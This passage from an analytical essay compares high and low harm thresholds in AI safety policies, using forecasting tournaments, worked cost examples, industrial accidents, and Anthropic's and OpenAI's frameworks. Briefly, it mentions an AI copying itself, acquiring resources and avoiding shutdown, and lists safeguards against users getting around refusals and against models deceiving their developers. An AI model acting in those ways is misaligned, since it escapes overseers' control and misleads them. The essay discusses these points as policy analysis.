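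Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as AI systems were approaching them. The timing of Anthropic's change somewhat supports that worry. Two months after removing the references to cyber operations, the company announced Mythos Preview, which could complete the simulated network attack. The timing doesn't show why Anthropic made the change, and the company can still restrict such a model under its other policies.

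### Forecasters who disagreed about the risk but not the priority

In the 2022 tournament, experts' median forecast for extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters', but the two groups largely agreed about where extra effort should go. At the start and end of the tournament, participants divided three resources among the dangers: an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on catastrophic risks.

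Both groups gave AI the largest share on every question in both surveys, with one exception. At the end, superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as currently underfunded but thought it deserved less total funding than nuclear risk.

This is evidence that priorities can stay the same even when the forecast changes a lot, but it doesn't test the harm threshold directly. The two groups used the same definition of disaster but differed in how likely they thought it was, and nobody had to choose between preventing pandemics and preventing bank fraud.

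The one exception might reflect a threshold effect. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were likelier than AI to kill a tenth of humanity but less likely to cause extinction, and the $50 billion question was about catastrophic risks. However, they had put AI first when they initially answered the same question, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. Experts' forecasts for their own fields were higher for AI at both thresholds. Nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.55% chance of causing extinction, while AI experts gave AI 12% and 3%.

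The institute's later study of skeptics and concerned participants suggests something similar. The two groups nearly agreed about a wide set of bad outcomes over 1,000 years. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Ezra Karger for 80,000 Hours, inferred that both groups should want many of the same precautions, though the skeptics would feel less urgency. But urgency can change the order, because someone who expects trouble in 2040 needs protections that work soon, while someone who expects it after 2100 could start with basic research.

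### Does a high threshold direct effort to where it saves the most lives?

One argument for a high threshold is that companies have few people who can test a model for dangerous abilities, and a threshold of 50 deaths would give them much more to test. They might spend months on faulty medical advice and miss a model's ability to design a virus. This argument is persuasive for a small safety team but less so for society as a whole, because the engineers who protect hospital computers are rarely the people who would otherwise study viruses.

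The other main argument is that the largest events account for most of the expected deaths, as LEAP's forecasts imply. But a danger can dominate the expected deaths without being the best place to spend the next dollar. Suppose a government has $10 million for one of these two invented projects:

| | Backup systems for hospitals | Pandemic defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a disaster | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
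| Deaths if it happens | 200 | 20 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 20 | 2,000 |
| What $10 million achieves | Halves the chance | Cuts the chance by 1% |
| Expected lives saved per year | 10 | 20 |

The pandemic causes 100 times as many expected deaths, but spending on it saves only twice as many lives. If the money cut the chance of a pandemic by 0.1% instead of 1%, it would save two lives a year and the hospitals would be the better choice. Hadshar argues more generally that the size of a risk doesn't matter if the risk is completely intractable, and that current spending also matters.

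A government that only counted events above its threshold would do worse than one that estimated lives saved. At a threshold of 50 deaths, the hospital project would look 50,000 times better than the pandemic project, because it prevents 0.05 disasters a year and the pandemic project prevents 0.000001. Raising the threshold to a million deaths would make the hospital project look worthless.

### Can small disasters teach people how to avoid large ones?

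A threshold of 50 deaths should usually be crossed much earlier than one set at a tenth of humanity. Supporters of a low threshold hope that people will learn from the smaller disaster and pass rules that prevent a larger one.

This has happened in other industries. In 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, Italy, released a cloud of dioxin. The release killed nobody at the time, but it led to a 1982 European directive on preventing major industrial accidents. The directive didn't apply in India, where a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984.

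The nuclear forecasts are a less hopeful example. People have had almost 80 years to study false alarms and crises that nearly led to nuclear war. Some of the tournament's forecasters tried to list these and estimate how close each came to war, but others questioned which incidents belonged on the list, and some incidents may still be classified. One team reported that the choice of historical base rate changed the answer by a factor of ten or more.

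Evidence about AI may not settle the disagreement either. Karger said that skeptics and concerned participants began about 25 percentage points apart on the probability of existential catastrophe, and that the answer to the most informative question resolving by 2030 would be expected to close only about one point of that gap. Most of the questions considered weren't about disasters, so an actual disaster might change more minds. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between people's short-run accuracy in the tournament and their beliefs about existential risk, so scoring forecasts of small disasters might not show whose forecasts of large ones to trust.

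One kind of warning seemed likely to change the skeptics' minds without any deaths. Their forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent group such as METR concluded that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They gave this finding only about a 1% chance by 2030. If supporters of a low threshold mainly want early lessons, a duty to report escapes and near misses would provide some before 50 people die.

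People can also draw the wrong lesson from small disasters. A wave of AI fraud would probably lead to stricter identity checks at banks, which would do nothing about an engineered virus. And some catastrophes may have no smaller version to learn from, since the first successful release of a highly contagious pathogen could cause a pandemic.

### Safeguards that serve both thresholds

How much the order matters depends on how far the same safeguards work against both kinds of disaster. The ratings below are rough judgments.

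| Safeguard | Cyberattacks and infrastructure failures | Engineered pandemics | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | Helps | Helps | Helps a little |
| Stopping users from getting around refusals | Helps | Helps | Little effect |
| Monitoring what AI agents do | Helps | Helps a little | Helps |
| Manual backups for hospitals and power grids | Helps | Little effect | Helps a little |
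| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | No effect | Helps | Helps a little |
| Testing whether a model deceives its developers | Helps a little | Little effect | Helps |

The safeguards that AI companies control tend to protect against more than one danger, while those that hospitals, banks and DNA suppliers control tend to be specific to one. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires the same High standard of security and of protection against misuse for biology and for cybersecurity. A company that built these for one area would already have much of what it needed for the other, so it might matter little which danger it put first. A government dividing money between DNA screening and hospital backups would find less overlap between the two.

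When the same safeguard applies to different levels of harm, the greater harm may require a stronger version. Anthropic recommends that companies guard against opportunistic theft of a model that could help make known biological or chemical weapons. For a model that could help invent far worse weapons, it recommends security close to RAND's fourth level, which would cost far more.

Anthropic has also changed its threshold for invented weapons. In February 2026 the category covered damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19, and by July it covered consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model that could help invent a disease about as deadly as COVID-19 would have met only the second threshold.

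### Harm that never arrives as a single event

High and low thresholds alike may miss some dangers. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which one overwhelming event destroys humanity or its prospects, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms build up until they pass a critical point. People usually call those smaller harms ethical or social risks and treat them as a separate subject. Toby Ord takes the decisive view and doesn't count "any combination of events that is bad in sum" as a catastrophe.

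Suppose ten years of AI-written propaganda leave most people unwilling to believe official warnings, while repeated cyberattacks drain hospitals of money and staff. Then an attack on the power grid that would once have killed 1,000 people kills 100,000. A single-incident clause would count the final attack, but the earlier harms might never have crossed any threshold, even though they account for 99,000 of the deaths. Lowering the threshold from thousands of deaths to 50 would still miss the propaganda if no single piece of it killed anyone.

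OpenAI's requirement that a tracked danger be instantaneous or irremediable makes it hard to track slow harms, such as damage to public trust. People don't feel this damage at once, and early on they could still repair it. By the time it was clearly irreparable, it would be too late to prevent it by testing new models for persuasion.

Ord's definition has the practical advantage of giving people a specific, decisive event to prevent. If any harm can count as a step toward catastrophe, people can claim the highest priority for nearly every complaint about AI, and the label no longer helps anyone choose which protections to put first. Elections, courts and journalists also have more time to correct slow harm. The main objection is that accumulating harm may weaken these same institutions.

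A threshold could cover some of this by adding up harm over a year, or by setting limits on rates of fraud or hospital shutdowns. That would favor protections such as resilient public services and reliable news, which wouldn't rank near the top in a search for either the next pandemic or the next 50-death accident. Whoever sets the threshold would still have to decide which harms belong in the same total and how much of the damage AI caused.

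### Several thresholds instead of one

A regulator could set several thresholds. It could require a report when an AI model might contribute to one death, a published safety plan at 50 deaths, and an outside review before release at several thousand. At a million, it could allow the government to stop training. The regulator would get early evidence from the low thresholds and still keep the most expensive protections for the most severe dangers. California's law already works a little like this. Developers must report some incidents after one injury, but the framework they publish deals with risks to more than 50 people.

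Anthropic's earlier policy had a capability threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and a higher one for a dramatic speedup in AI progress. At the lower threshold, Anthropic had promised to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic dropped that promise and kept only a threshold close to the higher one. But it also wrote that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

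More tiers mean more boundaries to argue about. Officials may also struggle to judge whether a model could help kill 3,000 people or 30,000, because estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If every tier requires the harm to come from a single incident, the tiers would still miss harm that accumulates over time.

### The incentive to stay just below

Any threshold gives a company a reason to argue that its model hasn't reached it. Suppose that crossing a threshold of 50 deaths adds $500 million in security costs. A company that estimates its model could contribute to an attack with 60 deaths could lower its estimate to 48 by assuming slightly faster ambulances. It wouldn't have to lie, because the estimate was already uncertain. Splitting the costs across five thresholds, at $100 million each, would reduce the reward for staying just below any one of them.

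Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy. Williams and Freund explain that reaching a higher capability threshold could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. The old policy also let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor lacked similar ones, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its own model added little risk. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 against a warning level of 2, but the closeness may be a coincidence and doesn't prove that the company gave in to such an incentive.

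The new policy requires risk reports every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. In these reports, Anthropic can admit that the industry's overall risk is too high without automatically having to pause. This should make it easier to be candid, but a candid report may have less effect. Williams and Freund worry that such a report won't attract as much attention as a pause, and that Anthropic will largely be assessing itself.

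The reports also create a threshold for outside review. According to Williams and Freund, an independent reviewer must examine a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic judges that it has redacted the report significantly. A model counts as highly capable if it could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in especially sensitive fields. A company that wanted to avoid outside review could dispute whether its model meets that definition or whether its redactions are significant.

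OpenAI reduces the problem differently. It says it will start working on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a capability threshold, before making a formal decision. Disputing the final rating then gains the company less time, as long as the staff who judge what is likely aren't under the same pressure as those who make the rating.
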